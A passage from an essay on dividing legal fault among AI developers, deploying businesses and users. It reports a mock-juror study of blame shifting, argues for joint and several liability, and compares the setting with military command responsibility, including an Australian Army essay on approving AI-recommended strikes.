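Nguyen and colleagues call this movement "blame leakage". Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system, 71 (73 per cent) increased the victim's share, the user's share or both by more than a small margin. That figure includes people who scaled everyone's share up evenly. Blame leaked to the victim or user in 26 of 95 answers (27 per cent) when measured against even scaling. The lower figure is better evidence that people were shielding the company, because American law commonly uses even scaling to reassign the share of somebody who cannot pay.

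No group in the experiment divided the fault a second time with the AI system still available to blame, so some of the shift may just be people changing their minds. Participants also decided alone, without hearing lawyers or talking to other jurors. And the company in every scenario had both developed and deployed the system, so the results do not show how jurors would divide fault between a developer and a business customer. Nguyen and colleagues expect developers and business customers to settle that division by contract. They also note that, for some discrimination claims over automated decisions, a Colorado law instead divides responsibility between developers and deployers by relative fault from January 2027.

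Their remedy is joint and several liability for careless deployers and users. This rule already lets injured people in California recover all their economic losses from any one party at fault. Suppose the booking company went bankrupt after the unsafe-default deletion. If each party owed only its own share, the restaurants would get $750,000 from the developer. Under joint and several liability, they could collect the whole $1 million from the developer.

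Learning about joint and several liability raised the proportion of answers that made the company liable by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, although the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 7.5. This somewhat eases the common worry that sympathetic jurors would find a rich company slightly at fault just to make it pay for everything. Joint and several liability would not help victims who themselves took on the AI system's share of the blame. In 23 of the 97 answers, victims took on blame this way and the user took on none of it.

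### Where the comparison with armies fails

A soldier has a duty to refuse a clearly unlawful order, and a court can punish a soldier who obeys one, so soldiers have a personal reason to refuse. An agent can also refuse a request, but it does so because of how the developer trained it, and the threat of punishment won't make it more careful. The booking company therefore lacks a safeguard that a commander can usually count on, and it needs an enforced rule or an attentive person instead.

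Armies also have people who can give orders to everyone involved. After the two Patriot shootdowns, the same government controlled the crews' training, their rules of engagement and the money for new software. The developer and the booking company have no common superior. Each can change its own layer but has to ask the other to change anything else. A court or regulator usually gets involved only after the harm.

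Developers also know far less about their customers than commanders know about their troops. A coding agent's developer may sell to thousands of customers without learning which of their databases matter or whether their engineers have had any training. The developer can also limit its liability to those customers by contract, while a commander cannot sign away responsibility for a subordinate's war crimes.

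Military commanders are beginning to face some of the same problems as deployers. An essay in The Cove, an Australian Army professional development site, describes a hypothetical officer who has ninety seconds to approve a target that an ally's AI system has recommended. Under Australian law, the officer must answer for the strike despite having neither produced nor reviewed the recommendation.

The essay suggests having the operator read out the system's confidence score, the model's name and the source of its data, and requiring a second officer to approve riskier strikes. It ends by reminding officers, "You can say no." Officers can refuse, but one who cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one in ninety seconds may refuse the wrong ones.

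Parts of the command rule apply even without soldiers or a chain of command. Whoever issues a permission should have to explain it, even if somebody else chose the wording. They deserve more blame for ignoring a specific warning than for missing a general one. Nobody should be blamed for failing to do something they had no power to do.

For compensation, the layer rule gives the most reasonable results in the four versions, provided that investigators compare costs to decide what each party should have done within its own layer. The restaurants should not have to wait while the others argue over percentages, so there is a good case for letting them collect the full amount from any careless company, which can then recover the rest from the others. However, a developer with 10 per cent of the fault could then end up paying for a bankrupt customer's mistakes.
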